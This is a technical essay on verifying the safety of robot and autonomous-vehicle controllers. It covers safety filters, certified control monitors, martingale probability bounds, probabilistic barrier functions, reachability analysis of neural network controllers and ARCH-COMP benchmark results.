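The model inside a filter is often much simpler than the machine. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) filter the robot's joint velocities as if the joints followed every command exactly. A second controller then computes the joint torques, accounting for the robot's weight and ground contact. Any tracking error, the difference between commanded and actual motion, counts as a disturbance, and input-to-state safety limits the resulting violation if the error is bounded. Lee and colleagues set the filter's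 parameters cautiously and tested it in simulation and on a real robot that walked, followed a remote operator and balanced on one leg. For an acceptance test, the tracking error becomes part of D, so the tester has to measure it during the fastest motions the robot is allowed to make.

### Infeasible commands and actuator limits

Sometimes no command satisfies the filter's condition. With α = 0.8 on the wet field, this happens even on the centre line. The margin there is 0.3 m, so the condition requires a margin of at least 0.24 m after the next step, but a push of 0.08 m can reduce it to 0.22 m however the robot steers. The robot is in no danger, but the designer has chosen too strict a condition, and α = 0.7 removes the problem.

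Limited steering is more serious. At 0.30 m from the line, the filter needs a correction of 0.08 m, so it fails if the steering can deliver only 0.07 m. Intervening earlier does not help, because a steady push of 0.08 m eventually moves the robot past the limit from any starting position. No filter can enforce the constraint in that case, so the operator has to reduce the speed, keep the robot off wet soil or accept a wider limit.

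When no command meets the safety condition, the software still has to output something. Engineers commonly relax the condition by the smallest amount that makes it solvable, which gives up the guarantee for that step. A tester should therefore ask for a log of every relaxation and treat those steps as not covered by the proof.

To avoid such states altogether, the designer has to include the actuator limits when computing the controlled invariant set, so that every state in it has at least one safe command that the actuators can deliver. This computation is manageable for simple linear models but becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows.

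### Corner cases for Comma AI's software

In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) used such a set both to test and to protect controllers. The controllers they tested included the open-source driving software of the start-up Comma AI. They computed controlled invariant sets for car following and lane keeping, with limits on wheel force and steering angle. In the lane-keeping model, the car drove at 20 m/s and had to stay within 0.9 m of the lane centre.

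The edge of a controlled invariant set is a good place to start a test. Staying safe from there is difficult but possible, so a violation is the controller's fault. Chou and colleagues sampled starting states from the edge and, for comparison, from the interior. They also computed the states from which a disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does, and the disturbance that does so. In some runs they applied this disturbance or a simpler adversarial one, such as hard braking by the car ahead. In others they applied no disturbance, or had the car ahead settle at the desired cruising speed.

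In car following, the car never crashed, but it broke at least one limit in the specification, such as the minimum distance to the car ahead, in 44% to 56% of runs from the edge and 15% to 43% of runs from the interior. The highest rate in each range came from runs where the car ahead settled at the cruising speed. In lane keeping, the car left its lane in at most 3.8% of runs from the edge and 0.6% from the interior, but it broke at least one limit, including those for comfort, in at least 87% of all lane-keeping runs.

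S-TaLiRo, a general-purpose search tool, found car-following violations in 68% of its attempts on the same software, but the violation started inside the invariant set in only 51% of attempts. For the other 17%, the test cannot show whether any controller could have avoided the violation. A developer can fairly object to failing an acceptance test because of a run that no controller could have passed.

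A supervisor can also use the same set, replacing a command only if that command could take the system out of the set. In the examples that Chou and colleagues plotted, the car stayed in its lane with the supervisor but left the lane with the original software alone.

These figures are weak evidence of how Comma AI's product performs on the road. The vehicle model was simple, and the lane-keeping module in that version was a conventional proportional–integral controller, not a neural network. The researchers also changed one vehicle equation in the software to work better with their model. Without this change, the car left its lane in every run on the hardest sequences of curves. The method needs only the controller's commands, so it would also work with a neural network, as long as someone can compute the set for the vehicle.

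### Why ordinary monitors fall short for cars

The supervisor in that study received the exact state of the car and shape of the road. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that this assumption is the main weakness of such designs for autonomous cars. Locating the road and obstacles is more complicated and error-prone than choosing a command. If the monitor relies on the car's main perception system, the safety argument depends on a large neural network that nobody can verify, but if it has its own simpler perception, it makes more mistakes.

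One paper lists three properties that a monitor needs. It should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), honest (intervening only when there is a real risk) and sound (preventing accidents across a wide range of normal conditions). Automatic emergency braking is not sound, because it may act too late to avoid a collision. Honesty and soundness together require sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

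Laser scanning in snow illustrates the conflict. A simple monitor could brake when the share of laser points coming from something close ahead exceeds a threshold. It would brake for snowflakes if the threshold were low and might miss a motorcycle if it were high. Filtering out the snow would solve both problems but would make the monitor too complex. This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and better verification tools could weaken it.

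Chow and colleagues propose that the main controller supply the evidence. With each command, it sends a certificate of selected sensor readings, each digitally signed by the sensor so that the controller cannot invent them. In the snow example, the controller chooses laser points that passed between the snowflakes, which is difficult, and the monitor only checks that these points cover the lane ahead without large gaps. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its points, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the command.

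The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale racecar, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted the clear path through the confetti and rejected the path with the cables. The monitor took 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's side. One setting of the gap limit would rule out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at a distance of 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph, which is enough to exclude a car but not a motorcycle.

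A second monitor checked whether the proposed lane lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they matched bright lines or edges in the camera image. On recorded drives with Comma AI's openpilot software, it caught several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lane lines when other cars hid them or the paint had faded, so it was not fully honest in the sense defined above. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

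Sunlight along a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking, so a third version also checked that laser points on the proposed lines lay on the ground. The controller calculated the ground plane and the monitor had no proof that it was correct, so the part of the system that has to be trusted still included a complex algorithm. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that a laser certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. A pedestrian can step into a clear path a second later, so the certificate would also need rules about how other road users may move.

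The argument is weaker for the crop-row robot's lateral limit. A surveyed line and a precise satellite receiver can supply the position without image recognition, and if the signal fails, the robot can usually stop safely. But a monitor that must detect a person lying between the plants has the same difficulty as one in a car.

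## Probability bounds under random disturbances

If disturbances have no firm upper limit, or one so large that a vehicle rarely encounters it, a tester can bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps instead of proving that the set is invariant. K has to be finite because under Gaussian noise the vehicle eventually leaves any bounded safe set.

Adding up a worst-case risk for each step gives a bound on the risk of the whole run, but this bound is usually loose. Martingale methods bound the risk of the whole run directly and require little information about the noise.

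### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its present value. A gambler's money is an example if every game is fair or favours the casino. The gambler may win for a while, but no betting system makes the expected amount of money grow.

Suppose a gambler plays only fair or unfavourable games, starts with £5, cannot go into debt and stops on reaching £10. The gambler's expected final fortune is at most £5. If the chance of reaching £10 were above one half, the expected fortune would be above £5, so the chance is at most one half. Ville's inequality extends this argument to any supermartingale that starts at W(0) and never becomes negative. The probability that it ever rises above a level L is at most W(0)/L.

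For a vehicle the danger is a fall in the margin h, so the proof needs a quantity that rises as h falls. Suppose that h never exceeds a cap B and that it shrinks on average by at most c per step:

E[ h(next) ] ≥ h − c

The expectation is taken given the past. The derivation in Cosner and colleagues' *Bounding Stochastic Safety* then has four steps.

1. Define W(k) = B − h(x(k)) + (K − k)c. The first part, B − h, is the margin already used up, and the last term is a reserve for the shrinkage still to come.
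2. Up to step K, W is never negative, because h never exceeds B.
3. W is a supermartingale. In one step B − h grows by at most c on average, while the reserve falls by exactly c.
4. If h drops below zero at any step up to K, W is above B at that step. By Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most W(0)/B.

Since W(0) = B − h(0) + Kc, the result is

exit probability ≤ 1 − (h(0) − Kc)/B

A tolerance ε lowers the bound to (B − h(0) + Kc)/(B + ε), because W must then rise above B + ε before the run counts as a failure.

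Safety filters often enforce E[h(next)] ≥ αh instead, with α just below 1. The same argument then gives an upper bound of 1 − α^K h(0)/B on the probability of becoming unsafe within K steps. This bound weakens quickly over long runs. With α = 0.99, the factor α^K is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 400.

If a margin starts at 5, with B = 10 and no expected decrease, Ville's bound is 0.50 for every K and every variance. No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because a margin that jumps at the first step to either 10 or just below zero, with almost equal probability, satisfies all the conditions.

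### Freedman's inequality

Real vehicles rarely lose their whole margin in one leap, and Freedman's inequality makes use of this. Cosner and colleagues replace the cap B with two other conditions:

- In any one step, h falls at most b below its expected value.
- The variance of h(next), given the past, is at most σ².

The bound uses two numbers. The first, a = (h(0) − Kc)/b, is the number of largest possible falls that fit into the starting margin, after subtracting the expected shrinkage. The second, v = σ²K/b², is the variance accumulated over the run in the same units. Then

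exit probability ≤ (v/(a + v))^(a+v) × e^a

The proof resembles that of Ville's inequality but uses an exponential of the used-up margin, with a term for the accumulated variance that keeps this exponential a supermartingale.

The next table applies both bounds to the margin that starts at 5, with B = 10, K = 100, b = 1 and c = 0. The last column gives the actual exit probability for a simple process that meets the conditions, in which h rises or falls by σ on a fair coin toss and stops changing if it reaches the cap.

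| σ | Ville's bound | Freedman's bound | Coin-toss process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.003 | Less than one in a million |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Freedman's bound is far better when the noise is small, but Ville's is better once σ exceeds about 0.41. A tester who has shown that the conditions for both bounds hold can use the smaller one. Cosner and colleagues prove a simple rule for when Freedman's bound is at least as good, but the rule is conservative, and in this example it covers only σ up to 0.22.

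Both bounds can also account for model error. If the vehicle model overstates the expected next margin by up to 0.01 at each step, the tester sets c = 0.01, which removes 1 from the starting margin over 100 steps. Ville's bound rises to 0.60, and Freedman's, at σ = 0.1, rises from 0.003 to 0.017. An error of 0.05 per step removes the whole starting margin, and neither bound is then informative. A small bias in one direction can therefore weaken the bounds more than random noise many times its size.

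Cosner and colleagues compared their bound with worst-case analysis by simulating a margin that keeps 99% of its value at each step and then receives a random push between −1 and 1. They used three distributions with mean zero and ran up to 400 steps. In the worst case, a margin that starts at zero falls to −63 within 100 steps and approaches −100 in the long run. Their formula gives a probability of at most 3.4% that the margin falls below −30 within 100 steps, whereas worst-case analysis shows only that it can fall that far. But if the pushes are uniformly distributed, the true probability is below one in a billion. In the simulations, too, the bound was much less conservative than the worst case but still well above the observed frequencies.

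### Choosing a better barrier function

Neither formula works well on the crop-row robot if the tester uses h = 0.3 − |e|. This h is largest on the centre line, so any push from there lowers it. With Gaussian pushes of standard deviation 0.05 m, the expected margin therefore shrinks whenever the robot is near the line, where it spends most of its time. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner et al.) gives a version of Ville's bound that handles this case. For a robot that starts on the line, with a tolerance of 0.05 m, the bound on the exit probability is 70% after one second and above 99% after five. The actual exit probability over a whole one-minute row is about 1.3%. Freedman's bound does not apply, because a Gaussian push has no maximum size and so there is no b.

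The remedy is to keep the same safe set but describe it with another function. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, use a function V that measures danger rather than margin. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set and at most η at the permitted starts, and may rise by at most β per step on average while the vehicle is inside. Then

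exit probability ≤ η + βK

For the crop-row robot, changing only the function, from the plain margin to V = exp(60(e² − 0.35²)), gives a much more informative bound. V equals 1 at an error of 0.35 m and is close to zero near the line, so small pushes there hardly change it. If the network follows u = −0.2e out to 0.35 m, V rises on average by at most 0.00017 per step. For a start on the line, the bound on the probability of reaching a 0.35 m error during the 600-step row is then about 10%, which is still too high to show that the robot meets a 1% requirement.

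Finding such a function by hand is hard for a vehicle with several state variables. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into cells and give V a constant value in each one. The expected next value of V is then the sum of each cell's value multiplied by the probability of landing in that cell. They show that a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve reliably, can find the cell values and a safe command for each cell together. They assume Gaussian noise for clarity, but the method needs only transition probabilities that can be computed or bounded.

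For an acceptance test, the tester would have to fix the commands to those of the submitted network, allowing for the range of commands within each cell, and let the program determine only the values. The number of cells is also a problem, because dividing each of four state variables into 50 intervals already produces 6.25 million cells.

### Walking robots

Cosner and colleagues applied Freedman's bound to a simulated two-legged robot walking past a round obstacle. The simulation simplified the robot to an inverted pendulum and updated once per footstep. The margin was the distance to the obstacle's edge. This distance has no upper limit, so the Ville-based bound did not apply.

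At each footstep, a random disturbance could shift the robot in any direction by up to a fixed maximum. The team derived b and σ² from the distribution of these shifts, with b equal to 5/3 of the maximum shift and σ² equal to half the square of that maximum. They ran 5,000 trials at three footsteps a second and compared the observed failure rates with Freedman's bound and with the earliest time a worst-case sequence of disturbances could cause a violation. Freedman's bound weakened gradually as the disturbance grew.

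Suppose the robot starts 1 m clear of the obstacle, the maximum shift is 10 cm and the controller keeps the expected clearance from shrinking. In the worst case, the clearance falls by 0.167 m per footstep, so a collision becomes possible at the seventh footstep, just over two seconds into the walk. By Freedman's bound, the probability of a collision in the first ten seconds is at most 8%. An assessor can compare this figure with an allowed probability, while the worst-case analysis shows only that a collision is possible. The study did not include a hardware test.

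In Cosner and colleagues' example of a four-legged robot on a path 1 m wide, noise reduces the margin in another way. The margin is h = 0.5² − y², where y is the robot's sideways distance from the centre in metres. A filter that ignores noise computes h at the robot's expected position. If the position has variance s around that point, the expected margin is lower by s, because a shift away from the centre reduces the margin more than an equal shift towards it increases it (a case of Jensen's inequality). The difference matters most near the edge, where the margin is small.

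The team estimated the gap from 15 minutes of simulated walking and subtracted it in the filter. They compared three controllers on a 7 m path, with 50 trials each. The controller without a filter had the largest violations, and the filter with the correction had the fewest and smallest. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. With the team's setting of α = 0.99 and a start in the middle of the path, the Ville-based bound on the probability of a violation reaches 63% after 100 control steps. The team describes its bounds as often quite conservative.

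### When the distribution is unknown

The martingale bounds require a reliable value for the expected margin at the next step. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres et al.) instead requires that, from every state in the safe set, some command satisfies h(next) ≥ αh with probability at least 1 − δ. A function with this property is a probabilistic barrier function, and δ is the risk allowed per step. The paper gives four ways to check the condition, depending on what the tester knows.

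Two of them use moments. If the tester knows the mean and an upper limit of the change in margin, Markov's inequality is enough. If the tester knows the mean and the variance, Cantelli's inequality requires the expected value of h(next) − αh to be at least

√((1 − δ)/δ)

standard deviations above zero. For δ = 0.1, that is 3 standard deviations. For the crop-row robot, 1% per row allows a risk of only about 1.7 in 100,000 per step, and the requirement becomes 244 standard deviations. With pushes of 0.05 m the robot would need an expected margin of 12 m inside a 0.3 m limit. If the tester knew that the pushes were Gaussian, about 4.2 standard deviations, or 0.21 m, would do. Knowing only the variance is therefore of little use for small risks over long runs.

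The other two ways use recorded disturbances. The first averages the change in margin over the samples and adds an allowance for sampling error. The second, the scenario approach, requires the command to be safe against every sampled disturbance. In the corridor simulation, with δ = 0.1 and 99% confidence at each step, the averaging method used 3,252 samples and the scenario approach used 113. The averaging method took about 4 milliseconds to compute a command, and the scenario approach took about 80.

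Halving the allowed risk roughly doubles the number of samples needed. For the crop-row robot, the simple formula that Mestres and colleagues quote for the scenario approach gives about 1.24 million samples to bound the risk at 1% per row with 95% confidence. At ten steps a second, that is 34 hours of recording, and in practice it would take longer because successive disturbances are not independent.

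The averaging method was also tested on a real four-legged robot, on a course 3 m long and 1 m wide with a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. Without a filter, or with one that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the permitted strip. With the probabilistic filter, it succeeded in four runs out of five, but five runs are far too few to confirm a probability. The filter's noise data came from 5,000 steps on the same course, so the result shows only that accounting for noise helps on known ground.

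Teuwen and colleagues reduce the caution and the data requirement by building the barrier function from flat pieces. The corridor needs two, one for each wall, so h is the smaller of 0.5 − y and 0.5 + y. For a flat piece, the effect of the noise does not depend on the command, so the filter needs only one number per wall, a quantile that the noise toward that wall rarely exceeds. If the noise is also the same everywhere, the tester can estimate these numbers once for the whole run, without dividing the permitted error β among the steps. For the crop-row robot, this cuts the data requirement to about 440,000 samples, or 12 hours.

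They compared their filter with the Ville-based one from *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty* on 20-step runs with known Gaussian noise. The underlying controller was designed to drive the robot towards a wall. Each observed rate comes from 5,000 runs.

| Allowed exit probability | Observed, Ville-based filter | Observed, flat-piece filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 3.7% |
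| 1% | No feasible command | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | No feasible command | 0.02% |

Where the Ville-based filter worked, it had fewer exits than the flat-piece filter at the same setting. The flat-piece filter interferes less and still works at the low probabilities that an acceptance test would require. But it is more cautious than necessary, with about half the allowed number of exits or fewer. This is partly because it divides the allowed risk equally between the walls, although a robot pressed against one wall is in almost no danger from the other.

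These methods also differ in computing time. In the comparison with 108,430 samples and unknown noise, the flat-piece filter took just over a millisecond per command on average. A method based on conformal prediction, which also estimates quantiles from samples, took about half an hour, and the team stopped it after ten steps.

Teuwen and colleagues point out that some neural networks are made of flat pieces, so the approach could in principle use a learned barrier function. Their experiments used hand-built functions with few pieces. They also assume that the barrier function allows a suitable command in every safe state, and anyone using a learned function would have to prove this separately.

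### A false claim of safety with probability one

A theorem in Clark's 2021 paper, which So and colleagues later disproved, stated that a system under continuous random noise stays safe forever if the average rate of change of h is at least −h wherever h is positive. Many controllers can satisfy this condition. At least five later papers had relied on the theorem by the time it was corrected. Clark co-wrote the correction with two others.

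In the counterexample, h is the position of a point that moves purely at random. Its average rate of change is zero, which is more than −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But if the point starts at 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the point has a 32% probability of reaching zero within one second and a 92% probability within 100 seconds.

The faulty proof divided time into intervals between successive moments when h crossed a chosen level above zero. But when continuous noise drives h across a level, h crosses it again infinitely many times within any interval that follows, however short. The crossing times therefore all fall at the same moment, and the proof doesn't cover any time after it.

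To repair the result, So and colleagues use the reciprocal 1/h, which becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. They show that if its average growth stays within a suitable limit, the probability that it becomes infinite in any finite time is zero. In terms of h, this means the average inward speed near the edge must be at least about s²/h, where s is the strength of the noise. If the noise alone would spread the vehicle's position by 0.1 m in one second, the controller has to produce an average inward speed of 1 m/s at 1 cm from the edge and 10 m/s at 1 mm. A vendor who claims safety with probability one under such noise should therefore have to show either how the controller can produce an inward speed that grows without limit or why the noise vanishes at the edge.

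### Worst-case or probabilistic bounds

Cosner and colleagues favor probabilistic bounds because, they argue, worst-case methods protect against adversarial disturbances that are uncommon in practice. For example, suppose each push in the wet field is independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.08 m and 0.08 m. The worst-case error is 0.40 m, so with a tolerance of 0.05 m the robot fails a worst-case test. Yet reaching 0.35 m takes a long run of large pushes to the same side, and the chance of this in a one-minute row is well under 1%. The robot comfortably passes the probabilistic criterion, and rejecting it would deprive the grower of a useful machine for very little gain in safety.

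Suppose the pushes have the same histogram of sizes, but each one lasts two seconds, like a gust or a patch of sloping ground. The chance of exceeding 0.35 m somewhere along a row is then about 97%. The worst-case limit of 0.40 m holds in both situations because it doesn't depend on how the pushes are distributed or whether they are independent, which is the main argument for worst-case bounds.

The example does not contradict the martingale theorems, which do not require independence, only that their conditions hold given everything that has happened so far. During a two-second gust, the last push predicts the next one, so the expected margin is lower than the model assumes and the condition fails. The mistake is checking the condition with an overall average. Tests of the residuals for correlation and heavy tails are therefore part of the evidence for a probabilistic bound.

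Even a small underestimate of σ can make Freedman's bound much too low. In the example with h starting at 5, assuming σ = 0.1 when the true value is 0.12 gives a bound of 0.3% instead of 1%.

Worst-case bounds depend on the hard limit D, and Freedman's inequality has a similar weakness because it depends on b, a hard limit on what can happen in one step. Ville's inequality needs no such limit, but its bounds are weak when the noise is small. The choice therefore depends partly on which assumption the tester can check. A tester can justify a hard limit if the system has a mechanical stop or a speed limiter, but can rarely justify one for weather or soil.

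One criterion can also combine a probability bound with a worst-case bound. For the wet field, a tester could claim that the error exceeds 0.35 m in fewer than 1% of rows if the pushes are independent, and that it never exceeds 0.40 m if no push exceeds 0.08 m. Suppose the plants begin at 0.40 m. If a gust makes the pushes dependent, the error can exceed 0.35 m in more rows than claimed, but the robot still does not touch the crop as long as every push stays within 0.08 m.

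## Reachability analysis of neural network controllers

Invariance proofs and martingale bounds both depend on a suitable set or function, which may not be known for a network with several inputs. Reachability analysis needs only the permitted starting states. It calculates which states the closed loop can reach from them, one step at a time, and compares them with the unsafe states.

### The forward loop

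The forward reachable set at step k contains every state the vehicle can be in after k steps. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to calculate, so a tool calculates a simpler shape that is certain to contain it.

1. Enclose the states the vehicle may be in now.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that enclosure.
3. Pass the states and commands through the vehicle model, including the motion between samples.
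4. Enlarge the result by the largest disturbance D.
5. Compare the result with the unsafe set. If the two don't overlap, use the result as the enclosure for the next step.

If no enclosure up to step K touches the unsafe set, the vehicle is safe for K steps from every permitted start and under every permitted disturbance. If a new enclosure also fits inside the previous one, the previous one is forward invariant, and the vehicle stays safe indefinitely.

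An overlap is inconclusive, as with any overestimate, so the tester then has to find a real violation or tighten the enclosure.

### A false alarm in one step

On the dry field, the crop-row robot's error ranges from −0.30 m to 0.30 m. The network follows u = −0.2e, so its corrections range from −0.06 m to 0.06 m, and the push ranges from −0.05 m to 0.05 m. Adding the three ranges gives a next error of up to 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.41 m, which is outside the limit.

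This is a false alarm, because the robot could reach 0.41 m only by steering further right at the right-hand limit, which this network never does. Writing the next error as 0.8e + d keeps the relation between error and correction. This gives 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29 m, as in the earlier hand calculation, so one step is enough to prove invariance.

Losing the relation enlarges the enclosure more with each step, because each step starts from an enclosure that is already too large. The table shows the largest error for a robot that starts within 0.20 m of the line.

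| Step | Relation lost | Relation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 m | 0.210 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 0.218 m |
| 5 | 0.87 m | 0.234 m |
| 10 | 2.54 m | 0.245 m |
| 20 | 17 m | 0.249 m |

The first method multiplies the range by 1.2 at each step, whereas the real robot shrinks it to 0.8 times its size before the push. By the end of a 600-step row, the first method's bound in metres has 48 digits.

A similar error, called the wrapping effect, occurs when a tool fits a box around a set that turns. A square 1 m wide that turns by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 m wide. If that box turns back by 45 degrees and the tool fits a new box around it, the new box is 2 m wide, although the original square is still 1 m wide. The effect matters for vehicles because heading and position change together.

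### What different enclosures keep

Real networks bend, which makes the relation between input and output harder to keep. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Call this function r. A tiny network with two such units can reproduce the robot's steering law exactly:

u = −0.2 r(e) + 0.2 r(−e)

For any e, one unit outputs zero and the other supplies the correction. The methods below give quite different bounds for this network, although the true answer is still 0.29 m.

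**Intervals** record only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. They are very fast to compute, but they discard every relation between quantities, so the result is again 0.41 m.

A **zonotope** represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. If e = 0.3a, a linear controller gives u = −0.06a, and the two terms combine to 0.24a because they share the symbol a. A zonotope cannot represent the bend of a ReLU exactly, so it encloses the unit's output in a strip with parallel sides and adds a new symbol for the strip's width. In the two-unit network the strips add 0.03 m, and the bound becomes 0.24 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.32 m. This is much tighter than the interval bound but still causes a false alarm. The number of symbols also grows with every step and every bend, so tools merge those with small coefficients and lose some of the relations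 between quantities.

**Linear bound propagation** places one straight line above each unit's output and another below it, and the two need not be parallel. The tool propagates these lines through the network to get bounds on the command that still depend on the state. Over this range, both r(x) ≥ 0 and r(x) ≥ x are valid lower lines, but using the first for both units gives 0.35 m, while using the second gives exactly 0.29 m and completes the proof. Verifiers such as α-CROWN therefore search for slopes that tighten the bounds.

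**Taylor models** are polynomials in the starting values plus an interval that covers the remaining error. They suit the smooth equations of a vehicle's motion better than the sharp bends in a network's function. For example, a vehicle at speed v and heading θ moves sideways at v sin θ. If the heading stays within 0.1 radians, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of at most 0.00017. At 0.5 radians the error can be about 0.021, over a hundred times as large. A higher-order polynomial reduces the error but takes longer to calculate, and any term moved into the interval loses its relation to the state.

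### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also divide the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Splitting the errors at zero solves the zonotope's problem, because one of the two units is always off in each half. The network is therefore exactly linear within each half, and the bound falls to 0.29 m.

Splitting can make even the interval method precise enough. With pieces of width w, its bound on the next error is 0.29 + 0.2w, so proving that the robot stays within 0.30 m takes pieces no wider than 0.05 m, which means 12 pieces. At 12 pieces per variable, a vehicle with four state variables has 20,736 combinations, and one with six has about three million. Good tools split only the variables and regions where the answer is still unclear, and analyse the pieces in parallel.

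### The ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs an annual friendly competition that includes neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 benchmarks and the results of five tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of those tools on the same benchmarks and hardware, as NNV did not return. In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged the results of all four repeatable.

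The tools combine the techniques described above. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because they multiply the symbols together. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both apply Taylor models to the vehicle, but CROWN-Reach applies linear bounds to the network and JuliaReach applies zonotopes. immrax combines linear bounds with intervals and flat-sided sets. NNV uses star sets, another representation that passes through a network layer by layer.

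Three of the benchmarks concern driving or ground robots.

- In adaptive cruise control, a car follows another that suddenly starts to brake with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². The gap must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel for five seconds, or 50 control steps. The model has six state variables, three for each car.
- In the unicycle benchmark, a simple car model with four state variables has to reach a small goal region within ten seconds, also 50 control steps.
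- In the navigation benchmark, a robot with four state variables has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds, or 30 control steps. One controller had standard training, and the developers trained the other on whole sets of states instead of single points to make it more robust.

The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to prove the property. The figures are from 2026, except NNV's, which are from 2025.

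| Tool | Cruise control | Unicycle | Navigation, standard | Navigation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 | 8.0 | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 | 10.5 | 135 | 22 |
| immrax | 0.12 | No result | No result | 33 |
| JuliaReach | 0.49 | 7.1 | Not proved | 7.6 |
| NNV | 27 | Not proved | Not proved | 405 |

The navigation results suggest that developers can train a network to be much easier to certify. Both the standard and the robust controller satisfy the requirement, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the standard one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

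The 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems. For 21 of them, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample in 2026. The verdicts had hardly changed since 2025, but the tools mainly got faster. JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14 and on the unicycle from 16 seconds to 7.

One of the two open problems is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four state variables and 40 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The craft can also start very close to that limit. In the worst corner of the starting set, it moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is even slightly too large there overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach could prove safety when the range of starting speeds was half as wide. The other open problem is a pole balanced on a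 cart, also with four state variables. The network updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control steps. CORA solved it only when each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting volume.

By comparison, CORA proved its claim for a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and nearly an hour for the same problem, and JuliaReach succeeded only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The number of state variables is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the horizon, the margin and the size of the starting set are also considered. Only the cart benchmark has more than 50 control steps, whereas the crop-row robot takes 600 in a single row. For such a robot, a tester should look for an enclosure that fits inside the previous one rather than follow all 600 steps.

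A "verified" result also applies only to the time span and disturbances analysed. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds, and the car in front is still travelling at roughly 23 m/s when they end. The unicycle model includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration, but JuliaReach treated it as a constant of unknown size, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run. The other two driving problems have no disturbance. None of the three therefore represents a robot that ruts can push 5 cm sideways in a tenth of a second.

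The assumed timing of the controller can reverse the result of the analysis. Most of the tools model the network as reading the state at fixed intervals and holding its command in between, as a digital controller does, while immrax models it as responding continuously. On a single pendulum, the other tools proved that the requirement held, while immrax found a run that violated it. Both results are valid because they concern different closed loops, but only one of those loops can match the machine under test.

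All the networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. They receive the state directly as a few numbers, so none of them has to process images.

### Backward reachability and the value function

Forward analysis computes the states the vehicle can reach from its starting states. Backward analysis begins with the unsafe states and finds every state from which the vehicle can reach them. These states form the backward reachable set for the chosen horizon, and all states outside it are safe starting points.

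The Hamilton–Jacobi method calculates this set from a value function V. For a fixed controller, V is the smallest margin h that the vehicle will have between now and the end of the horizon if the disturbance always does its worst. (This V is a margin, so larger values are safer, unlike the danger function V used for probability bounds.) At the final step K, V equals h. At each earlier step k,

V(x, k) = the smaller of h(x) and the lowest V(next state, k+1) over all permitted disturbances

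The calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. A negative V means that some sequence of disturbances breaks the constraint.

On the wet field, where the push can reach 0.08 m, the worst disturbance for the crop-row robot is always a full push outwards. With one step left, the robot can break its 0.3 m limit only if it is already more than 27.5 cm from the line. That threshold falls to 24.4 cm with two steps left, 15.6 cm with four, and 1.9 cm with six. With seven steps left, every starting position is unsafe, including on the line. The calculation also gives the sequence of pushes that causes each violation, which a tester can replay in a simulator.

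In continuous time, the step-by-step rule becomes an equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, h − V } = 0

H is the lowest value of ∇V · f over all permitted disturbances. The gradient ∇V points towards safer states and f is the velocity of the state, so H is the rate at which V changes under the worst disturbance. If the controller is not fixed, H is calculated with the best command at each state, and the result shows whether any controller could keep the vehicle safe.

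The method makes no assumption about the shape of the set, so it avoids the wrapping effect. But it usually stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million values for three state variables, 100 million for four, and a trillion for the six variables of the cruise-control benchmark. At four bytes per value, one copy of that last grid takes up four terabytes. The values between grid points are also approximate, and a strict proof has to account for that error.

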